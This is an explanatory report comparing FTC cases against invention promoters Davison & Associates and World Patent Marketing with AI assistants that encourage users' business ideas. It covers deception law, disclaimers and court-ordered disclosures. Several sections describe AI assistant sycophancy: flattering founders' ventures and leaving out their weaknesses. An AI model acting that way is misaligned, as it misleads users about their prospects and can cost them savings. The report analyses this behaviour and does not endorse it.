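# Invention promotion fraud rules and AI assistants that encourage users' business ventures

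## Why invention promoters are compared with AI assistants

An invention promoter is a firm that charges inventors to evaluate, develop, patent or market their ideas. Most customers are amateurs, who often know little about patents or manufacturing. Some promoters are honest, but US authorities have sued several firms that praised most of the ideas they received and charged thousands of dollars for services that seldom earned the inventor anything.

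AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask them for advice on many things, including whether an idea is worth their money and time, which inventors also ask promoters. Assistants tend to answer this question warmly. US law has dealt with over-encouraging promoters for decades, through court orders and a disclosure statute, and that experience may help in thinking about assistants.

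### How an invention promoter makes its money

An invention promotion firm sells its services in stages. It advertises in magazines or online and invites people to submit an idea for free. A salesperson replies with encouragement and offers a first report for a few hundred dollars. The firm then offers a second package of drawings, prototypes and presentations to manufacturers, for at least ten times the price of the report. The customer owes both fees whether or not the idea earns anything.

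Detailed figures on this model appear in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2006), issued after the trial of the government's suit against the promoter Davison & Associates. In the first half of 2005, the firm received 40,516 ideas. It offered its first package, at about $700, to 26,309 of the people who sent them, and 4,371 bought it. It offered the second package, at a flat fee of $8,000 to $14,000 or an hourly rate, to 3,455 of those buyers, and 920 bought it and paid in full, or about one for every 44 ideas submitted. At the flat-fee prices, the first package would have brought in roughly $3 million and the second between $7 million and $13 million, so most of the money came from the few customers who bought both. Royalties from licensed inventions made up less than 1% of the firm's revenue.

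The small share of royalties helps to explain the praise. Suppose, for illustration, that marketing an idea costs a firm $5,000 and a successful licence brings in $50,000. A firm that earns only royalties loses money, on average, on any idea with less than a one-in-ten chance of success, so it has good reason to turn weak ideas away. A firm that collects $10,000 in advance makes $5,000 on every idea, good or bad, and loses the sale if it tells an inventor that the idea is weak. This is a conflict of interest, in which an adviser gains from advice that may be bad for the person advised.

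The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive selling, bases its advice to inventors on the same reasoning. It tells them that reputable firms usually depend on royalties, and advises them to walk away from a firm that is enthusiastic about an idea but wants a large fee up front. It also warns of mass-produced "positive" reports meant to sell more services. A royalty clause in the contract offers little protection by itself. Davison's contracts gave the firm 10% of future licensing royalties. To customers this looked like a shared stake in the idea, but the firm hardly depended on that income.

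### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts warrant. Praising a good plan is not sycophancy, and neither is politely pointing out the faults of a bad one.

*Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (Lu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026), a review of 112 studies, gives a hypothetical example in which a founder asks an assistant, "Why will my sleep app for college students succeed?" The reply elaborates on the reasons for success. Each reason might be true on its own, but the problem is that the reply leaves out the app's weaknesses.

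AI assistants encourage users' ventures partly because developers train models on the answers users prefer, and users often prefer agreement. Models also write replies by predicting what text should come next, so a question that assumes success makes a reply about success more likely. People who already believe in their idea are likely to ask such questions. D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), whose study Lu and colleagues summarise, found that entrepreneurs' existing beliefs about their ventures shaped how they used AI, and that the replies then reinforced those beliefs.

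AI assistants often assess a business in a confident tone, with headings, figures and references. Lu and colleagues argue that founders may mistake this presentation for rigour and put less effort into independent checks, such as asking customers. An invention promoter's first report, with its patent search and survey of competing products, can impress an inventor in much the same way.

But the same review contains evidence in the assistants' favour. Csaszar and colleagues (2024) found that AI evaluations of startup business plans correlated positively with those of experienced venture capital and angel investors. A model may therefore be able to judge a plan usefully even when its reply to an eager founder doesn't include that judgement. If so, sycophancy is a different problem from ignorance, and perhaps easier to fix.

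### How many founders use AI

Hundreds of millions of people use assistants every week. The most direct figures on business use come from surveys of new founders by Gusto, a US payroll company. Lu and colleagues cite its finding that 47% of people who founded a business in 2024 used generative AI. *2026 New Business Formation* (Terrazas, 2026) reports that 60% of 1,051 founders who started in 2025 used AI to help launch their business. Three-quarters of those users, or 45% of all the founders, used it to develop business ideas. Among Generation Z founders, 71% used AI at launch, compared with 42% of baby boomers.

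Most of these founders would have started their businesses anyway. Half told Gusto that AI made starting up significantly faster or less expensive, and only 3% thought they probably would not have started without it. Still, Gusto's *A gender gap is emerging at the frontier of AI-enabled entrepreneurship* (2026) estimates that about 174,000 of the more than 5 million businesses launched in 2025 very likely would not have existed without AI.

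Both sources report a rise, but its speed is less certain. Terrazas describes 60% as double the rate of two years earlier, which implies about 30% in 2023. Lu and colleagues describe 47% as more than double the 2023 share, which implies less than 24%.

The surveys cover only people who started a business, which is a more serious limitation for the comparison with promoters. They leave out people who spent savings on an idea after an assistant encouraged them but never opened a business, and people whom an assistant talked out of a bad plan. "Developing business ideas" is also a loose category, since it can mean either brainstorming or asking whether to go ahead.

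### The US test for deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. It is not limited to one trade, so the FTC could use it against invention promoters long before chatbots were widely known. The FTC (1983) defined "deceptive" in a policy statement that remains its standard reference, and the court in the Davison case applied much the same test.

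The agency must show a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead, but it does not have to show that anyone was actually misled.

The test is how consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances would interpret a claim. A seller is not liable for every odd misreading, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. If a seller targets a particular group, however, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond. Its example is terminally ill people, who might be particularly susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. First-time inventors with high hopes could plausibly be another such group.

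The claim must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does about the product. The FTC presumes that express claims are material. In the Davison case, the court counted information about a transaction's economic viability as material, and a statement about an idea's chances of making money easily fits that description.

Courts judge whether a practice misleads by its net impression, the overall message a reasonable consumer takes from a sales communication. They do not judge each sentence separately, because a seller can create a false belief by arranging true sentences. In a later restatement of the test, the FTC (2016) noted that an advertisement's format also contributes to the impression.

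The FTC does not have to prove that a seller meant to deceive, but evidence of intent can help its case. If the seller meant consumers to understand a claim in a certain way, the FTC presumes this reading is reasonable and infers that the claim is material.

Much of what promoters and assistants tell people is opinion, such as "this is a strong idea", and the agency is more lenient about opinions. It generally doesn't act against opinions whose source and limits consumers understand, or against obvious exaggeration that they don't take seriously. But it can act if the speaker doesn't honestly hold the opinion or misrepresents the basis for it, or if the listener reasonably takes it as a statement of fact. An inventor who has just paid for an evaluation has good reason to take "strong idea" as a statement of fact.

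The FTC is also slower to bring a case over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because a seller who wants repeat customers has little to gain by misleading them. A promoter's $10,000 package has none of these features. Assistants are harder to classify because they cost little and people use them often, but a founder may need a year or more to find out whether an assistant's assessment of a venture was any good.

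### When a disclaimer works

A disclaimer corrects a misleading claim only if it is prominent and clear enough to change the net impression. Fine print may not be enough, and an accurate paragraph under a false headline may also fail because many readers stop at the headline. If a seller makes first contact through a deceptive claim, the FTC may find a violation even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. The FTC's *.com Disclosures* (2013) advises online advertisers to place a disclosure as close as possible to the claim it qualifies.

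A disclaimer must also address the misleading claim itself. Davison told customers that it could not guarantee financial success, but the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania held that this did not correct the impression the firm gave of its track record, partly because the warning did not directly address that record. When Davison presented its patent search, however, it stated plainly that it was not assessing whether the idea was patentable, and the court accepted that customers would no longer be misled on that point. The usual warning that an AI assistant can make mistakes looks closer to Davison's warning about financial success than to its patent search disclaimer, at least when it appears below a reply full of specific praise.

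The FTC has begun to apply the deception test to what AI models produce. In July 2026 it asked for comments on its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Politics prompted the draft, and in its announcement the FTC (2026) objected to companies that distort outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. But according to a law firm's summary, Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026), the agency also lists profit among the possible motives for steering a model away from the truth, and holds that the law is the same whatever the motive.

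Another law firm's account, Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), explains that the draft targets deliberate design decisions to put another objective ahead of accuracy without telling users, rather than errors that come from a model's technical limits. A company may make such a decision if it discloses it prominently, but a clause in the terms of service is not enough. The draft creates no new legal obligations. Sycophancy is hard to classify under this distinction, because a developer may never have wanted its model to flatter founders but did decide to train it on users' approval.

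### The comparison as a question

Invention promoters and AI assistants both give favourable verdicts to people who want to hear them. If the person carries on, the promoter may collect another fee, and the assistant's developer may keep a user, perhaps a subscriber. But a promoter charges thousands of dollars and sells services for the idea it has praised, often through salespeople who work from a script. An assistant costs little or nothing, and its developer sells general access to a model and may not know that the venture exists.

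The first question is whether an assistant's encouragement misleads people about their chances as a promoter's does, even though no salesperson is involved. If it does, the practical question is whether remedies designed for firms with a few thousand paying customers, such as publishing how many of them made a profit, can work for a product that answers millions of people and whose maker rarely finds out how their plans turned out.

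## The Davison case: praise that implied selection

Davison & Associates, a firm near Pittsburgh, began selling services to amateur inventors in 1989. The FTC sued it in July 1997 as part of Project Mousetrap, a crackdown on invention promotion fraud, and on the same day a judge temporarily barred the firm from making the claims at issue. The firm changed its sales materials and kept operating. The case did not go to trial until June 2005, without a jury, and Judge Gary Lancaster ruled for the FTC in March 2006. Because of the delay, the court could examine both the original business and the version the firm had redesigned under a court order.

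### How the firm praised an idea

An undercover investigator who posed as an inventor named Dave Polski gave the fullest account of the early sales calls. He submitted a baseball cap with a clear sleeve for an identity card. According to the FTC's *Brief in Support of Ex Parte Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (1997), the salesman Thomas Dowler called the investigator's logic "awesome" and was surprised never to have seen such a product on sale. Dowler then took the cap to a "review board" and reported that the meeting had gone "extremely well". He later told the investigator that the cap had more market potential than 80% of the ideas the firm reviewed, but in the recorded calls he never said it would make money.

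The investigator had copied the cap from an existing patent. Davison's patent search found that patent, and Dowler presented it as a chance to "leap-frog" the earlier design. Gerald Udell, a marketing expert who gave evidence for the FTC, read the firm's reports to several inventors and found no negative comments in them, although he had never seen a new product idea without drawbacks.

The FTC's lawyers wrote this brief to win an emergency order before Davison could reply, so it presents only evidence they chose. Even so, it includes two ideas that Davison quickly rejected, a toothbrush with disposable bristles and a guard against car dents. The lawyers wrote that the firm's reports "almost invariably" recommended going ahead, but by the time of the trial, the undisputed figure was more than half of the time. So Davison did turn some people away, and the court had to decide what customers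 took its praise to mean.

### The six alleged claims

The FTC accused Davison of making six false claims, openly or by implication. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania upheld four of these accusations in full and one in part, and rejected one.

| Claim that the FTC attributed to Davison | The court's decision |
|---|---|
| Customers have a reasonably good chance of financial gain | Proved |
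| The firm has helped many customers' ideas become profitable products | Rejected: Davison did not make this claim |
| The firm has helped certain named inventions become profitable products | Proved |
| The firm has a vast network of companies with which it regularly negotiates licences | Proved |
| Customers need the firm's services to license their ideas | Proved |
| The firm prepares objective, expert analyses of patentability and marketability | Proved for marketability; proved for patentability only before the 1997 lawsuit |

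The FTC traced what had happened to the named inventions, which the firm's brochures had presented as "success stories." The inventor of Bark Buddies, a set of environmental characters for children, paid Davison about $5,000 and earned less than $50 in royalties. The Snag-Buster, a device for freeing fishing lures, sold 182 units in three years. The EnviroGolf, a tent for golfers at practice ranges, fell over in gusty winds, so it sold only ten units. Davison advertised the Puzzle Sorter as a worldwide product, but the court found no sales of it in the firm's records.

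Davison never said these products were profitable, but the court held that customers who read that thousands of parents had bought a product would reasonably assume it had made a profit. After the lawsuit, the firm stopped using these examples, but it still instructed staff in its scripts to cite confidentiality if a customer asked whether a particular product had made money.

Davison's claim about its network of companies was partly true. It may have had close contacts at a handful of small firms, but it implied that it had them at hundreds of large ones. Its salespeople would say they had found a corporate "match" for an invention when Davison had only looked up a company in its database that made similar products.

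Davison also told customers that its prototypes and presentations were a "necessity" for dealing with large corporations. The court accepted that customers expect salespeople to exaggerate the need for what they sell. But Davison presented itself as an expert on licensing and used that apparent knowledge to persuade customers that they needed the service.

### From praise to a reasonable chance of profit

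The court's most important reasoning concerns the claim that customers had a reasonably good chance of financial gain. Davison seldom made this claim explicitly, so the judge had to explain how customers would have inferred it.

The judge began with the firm's many statements that an idea was valuable, original or exciting. A reasonable customer would conclude from them that Davison had chosen this idea and turned many others away, and would then assume that it had some reasonable chance of success. The judge considered both inferences sensible, but they led customers to a false belief because Davison was not selective.

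Davison offered its first package to about two-thirds of the people who sent in an idea. Before the lawsuit, it offered the second package to more than half of those who had bought the first. Afterwards that share rose to about 80%, even though staff had toned down their praise and no longer mentioned a review board. The court found that the new sales language still gave customers the false impression that Davison had picked a limited number of ideas.

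The share of submitted ideas that an adviser judges worth pursuing is its favourable-verdict rate, and it limits how much a favourable verdict can tell an inventor. The limit follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

chance of success after approval = base rate × share of eventual successes that the adviser approves ÷ favourable-verdict rate

The base rate is the share of all comparable ideas that succeed. An adviser can approve at most all of the ideas that will succeed, so an approved idea's chance of success is at most the base rate divided by the share of ideas the adviser approves.

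Suppose one idea in 200 would make money. If a firm approved only 2% of ideas and never missed a good one, an approved inventor's chance would rise from 0.5% to 25%. If the firm approved 65% of ideas, the chance could rise to no more than about 0.8%, however good its judgement. A customer who knows that a firm approves 65% of ideas has little reason to be encouraged by its approval, but Davison's customers did not know this, and Dowler's remark about the 80% suggested a much stricter standard.

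The court rejected only one of the FTC's accusations, that Davison had implied that many of its customers made a profit, and the rejection fits this account. The judge reasoned that any reasonable customer could see that success was the exception. In his view, the firm depended on customers knowing this and worked by convincing each one that theirs was the rare idea. One customer, a Ms Ross, paid Davison about $12,000 to promote a redesigned hand-lotion bottle. She had told the FTC that she knew there were risks but believed that the firm's experience would overcome them.

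A general warning that most inventions fail does little for someone in this position, who already accepts it but believes that an expert has found an exception. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot about a business plan has probably heard that many new businesses fail, and a reminder may not change what they take from specific praise. But an assistant doesn't choose which ventures to take on as clients, so if users believe that it has singled out their idea, the wording of its reply probably persuaded them.

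### The offer to "work for free"

Davison's royalty arrangement supported the same false belief. After the lawsuit, the firm took its 10% share of royalties under a Contingency Agreement, in which it promised to look for a company to license the invention. It described this as working for free. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania reasoned that customers would expect a company to work for free only on ideas with a reasonable chance of paying off.

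The agreement required the customer to supply a virtual reality model or a prototype before Davison would approach any company. It allowed customers to get these from another supplier with Davison's approval, but in practice they had to buy Davison's own second package. Davison therefore collected its main fee before the free work began.

The judge noted that contingency arrangements are not illegal in themselves. This one was deceptive because the royalties mattered so little to the firm. If they made up less than 1% of its $18 million revenue in 2004, they would have come to less than $180,000.

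The FTC had similar figures for the 1990s. According to TribLive's *Inventors tell of dashed dreams*, a newspaper report written before the trial, customers paid the firm more than $7.2 million between 1994 and 1997, and the firm produced $30,000 for them. That is about 42 cents for every $100 in fees.

An earlier version of the arrangement may have been even more persuasive. Dowler told the undercover investigator that the royalty made the firm and the inventor "a team" with the same goals. The fee for the second package then ran from $8,450 to $12,450, depending on how much of the future royalties the customer signed over, with customers who gave up a larger share presumably paying less. A customer could easily have seen the discount of up to $4,000 as the firm's estimate of what those royalties were worth.

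### The sales figures for early 2005

Figures for the first half of 2005 show how Davison's business worked after eight years under the temporary order. The percentages below come from the court's numbers.

| Stage | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Sent in an idea | 40,516 | |
| Received an offer of the first package | 26,309 | 64.9% |
| Bought the first package | 4,371 | 16.6% |
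| Received an offer of the second package | 3,455 | 79.0% |
| Bought the second package and paid in full | 920 | 26.6% |

Few inventors reached the last stage, mainly because most declined to buy Davison's packages or did not finish paying for them. Davison itself turned away 35% of the ideas at the first stage and 21% of its customers at the second. Of the people who received an offer, 83% declined the first package, and 73% either declined the second or did not finish paying for it.

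At Davison's prices, the two packages together would have brought in between $10.4 million and $15.9 million in those six months. This estimate is rough because some customers paid by the hour, and the figure of 920 leaves out those who had paid only part of the fee. Revenue for all of 2004 was $18 million, which suggests the true total was near the bottom of the range, unless sales were growing quickly.

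The same figures suggest what honesty would have cost the firm. The fees averaged about $400 to $600 across everyone who received a first offer, and the second-package fees averaged about $2,100 to $3,700 across everyone who received a second offer. If the people Davison turned away would have bought at the same rate as the others, it gave up those amounts on average with each rejection, before subtracting the cost of doing the work.

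### How the 2002 disclosure overstated the firm's record

A 1999 federal law requires invention promoters to give customers certain figures about their record before signing a contract. In its 2002 disclosure, Davison told customers that it had assisted 817 clients who wanted licensing services in the previous five years. It said it knew of 30 projects that had won licences and ten that had brought their owners financial gain "since 1990".

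A customer who divided ten by 817 would get a success rate of 1.2%. Even that low figure overstates the rate, because Davison counted its successes over about twelve years and its clients over only five.

An older document helps correct for this. In September 1996, Davison told a Minnesota customer, under that state's own disclosure law, that five people had made a profit since December 1989, out of 435 contracts. If those five are among the ten in the 2002 disclosure, only about five more people had profited since, and five out of 817 is 0.6%. The FTC doubted that even the first five were genuine, since Davison would surely have put profitable inventions in its brochures instead of failures.

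The Minnesota customer, Ms Leistikow, had already paid $790 for a report on her idea, a bib for commuters. After she received the figures, she did not buy the second package. One customer's decision is weak evidence, but it suggests that plain figures can affect a customer's choice even after weeks of encouragement.

The figure of 817 also left out everyone who had bought only the first package. Davison could argue that this package was research, which the 1999 law exempts from the client count. The judge found that, as the firm ran its business, the research was inseparable from licensing. One sales script described it as something to get "out of the way" before contacting companies. He concluded that thousands of people had bought the first package and that at best dozens had obtained licences. The customer success rate here is the share of all paying customers who earned more from their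 idea than they paid the firm. If 5,000 people had bought the first package over five years, for example, ten successes would give a rate of 0.2%, and five would give 0.1%.

Davison also defined profit generously. Because it treated the Contingency Agreement as free, it counted anyone who earned even one dollar in royalties as having made a profit, whatever they had paid for a prototype. The court noted that correcting this would change the number of successes only slightly. The firm also put its figures in a paragraph about how the parties should send each other notices, and added that 120 more projects were "under corporate licensing review".

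The FTC had not accused Davison of breaking the 1999 law, and the court did not decide how far the exemption for research extends. The court treated the disclosure as further evidence that the firm had misled customers about its record. A promoter could therefore at least arguably satisfy a disclosure statute and still use the required figures to deceive customers.

The two sides never agreed on a success rate. George Davison, the founder, swore that his firm had produced profits for 3% of the products it marketed. The FTC said that less than 1% of customers earned more in royalties than they had paid. Davison was counting marketed products and the FTC was counting customers, which may account for much of the gap.

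The firm's lawyers also argued that profit was not customers' only purpose. According to the court filings that TribLive described, many customers wanted to work with designers and see their idea become a real product. Some probably did want this, but Davison's staff sold the service by talking about manufacturers and licences. Roosevelt Allen, an Alabama inventor with an idea for holding ladders against poles, mortgaged his home for $12,450 after staff told him that they had found an interested manufacturer.

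### Why one disclaimer worked and others failed

Davison's first package contained patent research and market research, each with a disclaimer. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania accepted the patent disclaimer but rejected the market disclaimer.

Davison's early patent disclaimer had failed. Before the lawsuit, the firm told customers that the patent search would help them understand the "viability" of their ideas. It warned that only a registered patent attorney or agent could advise them on legal protection, but added that its own registered agent had done the search. A customer would naturally conclude that the agent had found the idea patentable. In the later version, Davison corrected that impression next to the search.

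For the market research, Davison relied on the statement that nobody can predict how a product will sell until it is in the shops. This is true, but the FTC had accused the firm of pretending to provide an expert analysis of the market, not of guaranteeing sales. A customer could accept that all forecasts are uncertain and still believe that experts had studied the market and found it promising. The report's section on competing products and the sales calls about how unusual the product was both encouraged that belief.

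More direct statements in the contracts did not protect the firm either. Davison wrote in the contract for the first package that the research was not meant to evaluate market potential, and in the Contingency Agreement that most products do not win a licence. Its contracts also included integration clauses, which make the written document the whole agreement and cancel a salesperson's promises. The court held that these clauses were no defence, because the harm came from the misrepresentations that had led customers to sign.

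The FTC had compared the firm's warnings to a game of craps, in which the house cheats a gambler if it uses loaded dice, even if he knows he will probably lose.

### The ten-item statement and the other terms of the order

Judge Lancaster thought that Davison might well change its methods again and carry on deceiving people, because it had done so after the first order. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania's *Order for Permanent Injunction* (2006) therefore went further than a ban on false claims. It required an affirmative disclosure statement, a separate document in which the firm had to set out its record before taking a customer's money. The judge justified this by the firm's "blatant, varied, and repeated misrepresentations". The statement had to give:

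1. the number of people who had submitted ideas in the past five years;
2. the number to whom the firm had offered a research package;
3. the number to whom it had offered a licensing agreement, such as the Contingency Agreement;
4. the number who had signed or bought a research package;
5. the number who had signed a licensing agreement;
6. the number to whom it had offered a prototype package;
7. the number who had signed or bought a prototype package;
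8. the number of customers, unconnected with the firm, who had obtained a written licence from a company also unconnected with it;
9. the number of those licence holders who had earned more in royalties than they had paid the firm under all its agreements;
10. the percentage of the firm's income that came from royalties on those licences.

A customer could compare the number of ideas submitted with the number of offers made to see how often the firm judged ideas favourably. The number of profitable licences showed the firm's actual record, and the royalty percentage showed whether it had a real stake in its customers' success. The list also filled the gaps in the 2002 disclosure by including research customers and counting every fee in the definition of profit.

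The order also required Davison to send the statement within three business days of first receiving an idea, with no other information in the document and with figures no more than 60 days old. Davison could not initiate contact for the next three business days, which gave the customer time to read the numbers without a salesperson on the phone. It could not accept any money until the customer had signed and returned a copy.

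If Davison mentioned a particular invention in its advertising, it had to state whether the inventor had made a net profit, again counting all fees. If a customer asked whether a product had made money, staff had to answer but could keep the amount private. When the firm claimed a match with a company, it had to disclose how many ideas it had submitted to that company in five years and how many licences had resulted.

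The court also wrote some of Davison's disclaimers. Before customers bought either package, the firm had to tell them in writing that they might be able to get a licence without buying it. In its reports, it had to state in capital letters that it was not giving an opinion on patentability, and that its research on competing products was not an expert opinion on the market. The judge had found that a direct disclaimer beside the patent search worked, and he now required one beside the market research too.

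For five years the FTC could send investigators posing as customers to check that the firm obeyed the order. This made sense because Davison did much of its persuading by telephone, so its written materials would not reveal everything. Davison also had to keep its sales scripts, the complaints it received and any material that contradicted its advertising, and to get a signed acknowledgement of the order from every employee.

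### The $26 million judgment and the 2008 settlement

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania's *Order of Final Judgment* (2006) held two companies and three members of the Davison family liable for $26 million, with one person's share capped at $8 million. The judge added $8 million in revenue from before the lawsuit to the $18 million that the firm earned in 2004. He left out other years because the FTC had not presented enough evidence of revenue in them. He described the award as compensation for customers, not a penalty.

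The FTC could not obtain the money in the same way today. Judge Lancaster relied on section 13(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which allows the agency to seek injunctions in court. According to Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the Supreme Court has since held that this section does not authorise restitution or the surrender of profits. The decision left in place the power to order a firm to change its conduct.

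Davison appealed, and the two sides settled in July 2008. The FTC announced that the defendants would pay $6.9 million in cash and give up other property worth $3.1 million, including homes, and that the $26 million judgment would then be suspended. The settlement kept the disclosure statement and extended it to the firm's websites and advertising. The firm had to show in bold both the number of customers in the past five years who had earned more than they paid and the share of its income that came from royalties.

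The first refunds went out in spring 2009. Leonard (2009), in *Inventors misled by Davison start getting back 6 cents on $1*, reported that the FTC had posted about 34,000 cheques, each for roughly 6% of what the customer had paid. A man who had spent $685 on research for a levelling tool received $42. A woman who had paid $10,000 to license a decorative plate received $622. If the cheques totalled about $7 million, all at that rate, the recipients had paid Davison around $115 million, more than four times the original judgment.

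## World Patent Marketing: scripted praise and failed disclaimers

World Patent Marketing, an invention promoter in Miami Beach, began selling evaluations, patent applications and marketing to inventors in 2014. By January 2017 it had taken in about $26 million. The FTC sued the firm and its founder, Scott Cooper, on 6 March 2017. The next day a federal judge froze their assets and appointed a lawyer, Jonathan Perlman, as receiver to take control of the firm on the court's behalf.

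World Patent Marketing told customers more bluntly than Davison had that most inventions fail, so its case is a good test of general warnings. Judge Darrin Gayles heard five witnesses in April 2017 and ruled in August that the FTC was likely to win. The defendants settled the next year, before trial, without admitting or denying the allegations, so the court's findings are preliminary. However, Cooper or his lawyers conceded several of the most important facts.

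### From the first call to the $65,000 package

Most customers found the firm through a television or internet advertisement. Its website showed success stories, the logos of Walmart and Target, and a list of distinguished advisers. Customers then described their idea to a salesperson, who almost always called it great, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2017). The salesperson asked for a written description so that a "Board" or "Team" could consider the idea.

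The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Preliminary Injunction* (2017) reproduces the sales scripts for the next steps. A salesperson called to say that the review was taking time because the company was "so selective". In a second call a few days later, the company congratulated the inventor and said that the review team had held its final meeting, the research showed "definitely potential to patent your idea", and the company loved the idea. The firm had written this praise in advance, leaving a blank for the salesperson to name the idea.

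The customer could then buy a report called the Global Invention Royalty Analysis for up to $2,000. It contained a drawing, a patent search, a market study and usually a score. Salespeople credited the market study to a "Harvard University & MIT Research Team", and while customers waited for the report, they called to say that the "University" had given the idea a green light. Salespeople described the score as good in almost every report. By then the customer had received favourable verdicts from what looked like four separate sources: a salesperson, a review team, a university and a written report.

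The company then sold its main product, packages of patent applications and publicity that cost from $8,995 to $64,995. The most expensive package promised a "global patent", which does not exist, at no further cost. An inventor can file one international application, but it only preserves the right to seek patents for 30 months, during which the inventor must apply and pay in each country separately.

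Perlman (2017), in *Receiver's First Interim Report*, calculated from World Patent Marketing's accounts that the packages brought in $17.5 million, or 67% of the firm's revenue. He also found a list of 1,504 buyers. If the list is complete, they paid an average of about $11,600.

### The review team and the other experts

The court found no evidence that the review team existed. Johnny Graham, who ran the Chicago sales office at 23, told Perlman that he had believed in the team when he joined and later learned the truth. Managers trained staff to approve every idea unless it was so preposterous that the customer might be an undercover investigator. Another salesperson described the approval process as "just me deciding whether something was too crazy or not".

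The firm's lawyers conceded that it had not rejected many ideas and maintained that it had rejected some, but they produced no evidence of any rejections. They also argued that an outside contractor had given each idea a cursory review. The firm did not start paying that contractor until October 2015, long after its salespeople had begun telling customers about the review team.

The firm screened only for investigators, not for bad ideas, and gave nearly 100% of submissions a favourable verdict. Its approval was therefore even weaker evidence of an idea's merit than Davison's.

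The claim about university researchers had slightly more basis in fact. A Baylor University professor prepared the market studies for a short time without the university's authorisation, and then a Harvard graduate student took over. In July 2015 a lawyer for Harvard asked Cooper to remove the university's name from his press releases. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida found no evidence that Harvard, Baylor or MIT had ever had a relationship with the firm.

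IPWatchdog reported that the advisory board was made up of real people, including Matthew Whitaker, who later became acting US Attorney General. One sales script included an instruction to mention the board early to "build credibility". But at least six members had never advised the company, and nobody had asked them to review inventions. Customers still trusted the list. One said he had looked at the names and concluded that such people would not lend them to an illegitimate company.

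Hardly anyone seems to have read the customers' ideas. In March 2016 a brother and sister compared the reports they had bought on two different inventions and found that the "unique aspects" sections were identical. Graham complained to a manager that the reports were fraudulent, and the manager replied that they carried a disclaimer. In 2017 the firm and its contractor drafted a patent application for an invention called "not telling" and described as "im not telling you".

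### The success stories

World Patent Marketing advertised Steven Harris, the inventor of a pet product called Teddy's Ballie Bumpers, as a success. It announced that it had secured a US patent for him and that online sales had started. Harris told the court that he could not patent the product because someone already held a patent on a similar one, a patent the firm's analysis had missed. He had paid nearly $20,000 and earned nothing. At least three other customers relied on the firm's story about him when they decided to contact it.

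Cooper agreed that no inventor had ever made a profit by using the firm's services. The firm earned a total of $4,853 from product sales through its website and Amazon, about two cents for every $100 of revenue.

In the autumn of 2016 the firm moved from selling patents towards product development, and its new report no longer assessed whether an idea was patentable. But salespeople sent the report with an email congratulating the customer and putting a value on the patent, from $1.05 million to about $4 million. They sent about 100 of these emails in early 2017. The manager who oversaw the firm's contractors told Perlman she had no idea how they had arrived at the figures. Like Davison, the firm had changed its product but kept praising its customers' ideas, and the court refused to treat the old practices as finished.

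### Four answers to the disclaimer defence

The firm's lawyers argued that it had warned customers repeatedly. It had written on its homepage, "There are no guarantees. Most inventions fail. Those are the facts." It had also published an article titled "What are my chances of getting rich off a new invention? NOT GOOD!"

No client had received a net profit from any of World Patent Marketing's services. In the contract for the first report, the firm came close to admitting this. It wrote that no client had received a net profit or licence "solely as a direct result" of the report, but added that the report was only one piece of the puzzle. Together, the word "solely" and this remark made the clients' lack of success look like a reason to buy the firm's other services.

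The FTC's account of the ruling lists four reasons the court rejected this defence. The court began with the principle that "buyer beware" does not excuse a seller who misrepresents what it sells. It relied on an earlier case in which a company led people to believe they were buying major medical insurance, then sent them documents after the sale revealing that they had joined a trade association with a discount plan.

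It next considered whether customers would have seen the disclaimers. World Patent Marketing included none in the contracts for its packages. The market study's disclaimer was in ordinary type within a report of more than fifty pages. Customers who did not visit the website or regularly read the firm's emails might have missed the other warnings.

The court held that even clear written warnings had not changed the net impression, because salespeople had orally promised financial gain. It found no script that had them repeat the warnings.

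Last, the judge considered customers who had read the warnings but had also heard from salespeople that the firm rejected most ideas and loved theirs. The judge thought these customers would probably conclude that inventing was so difficult that it was wise to hire the firm. One customer, Ryan Masti, had testified that Cooper's statements about the high failure rate made him "feel more comfortable about joining World Patent Marketing".

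A firm could address the second and third objections by printing its warnings in larger type and having salespeople read them aloud. That would not address the fourth, and might make the problem worse, because the warning had become part of the sales pitch.

### Why specific praise defeats a general warning

Like Davison's customers, Masti could accept that most inventions fail and still believe in his own. The warning may even make the praise more persuasive, because being selected by an expert means more when failure is common. The formula from the Davison case divides the base rate by the favourable-verdict rate, and a general warning corrects only the customer's estimate of the base rate.

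Suppose a customer believes at first that one invention in 20 succeeds and that the firm accepts one in ten. Approval could then mean up to a 50% chance of success. He reads on the website that the odds are terrible and lowers his estimate to one in 100. Then a salesperson tells him how selective the company is, and he guesses that it accepts only one idea in 50. Approval could still mean up to a 50% chance, so he remains just as hopeful about his own invention even though he is much more pessimistic about inventions in general.

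Two facts would have refuted this reasoning: the firm accepted almost every idea, and none of its customers had made a profit. Both facts are about the adviser rather than about inventions. The standing notice that an AI assistant can make mistakes includes no comparable facts about the assistant, such as how often it approves of users' plans.

The evidence for this effect is limited. Masti was one witness, called by the FTC, and the judge had no survey or experiment to draw on when reasoning about what customers would probably believe. The firm had also lied about shops, universities and patents, so the case cannot show how much praise alone would have misled customers.

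World Patent Marketing argued that its claims were puffery, meaning boasts that no reasonable buyer relies on. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida rejected this because the success stories were specific claims that could be true or false. It did not have to decide whether "the company loved your idea" would have been unlawful by itself. An assistant that calls a plan brilliant, without inventing a review team or a satisfied customer, would raise that question.

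### Threats against customers who complained

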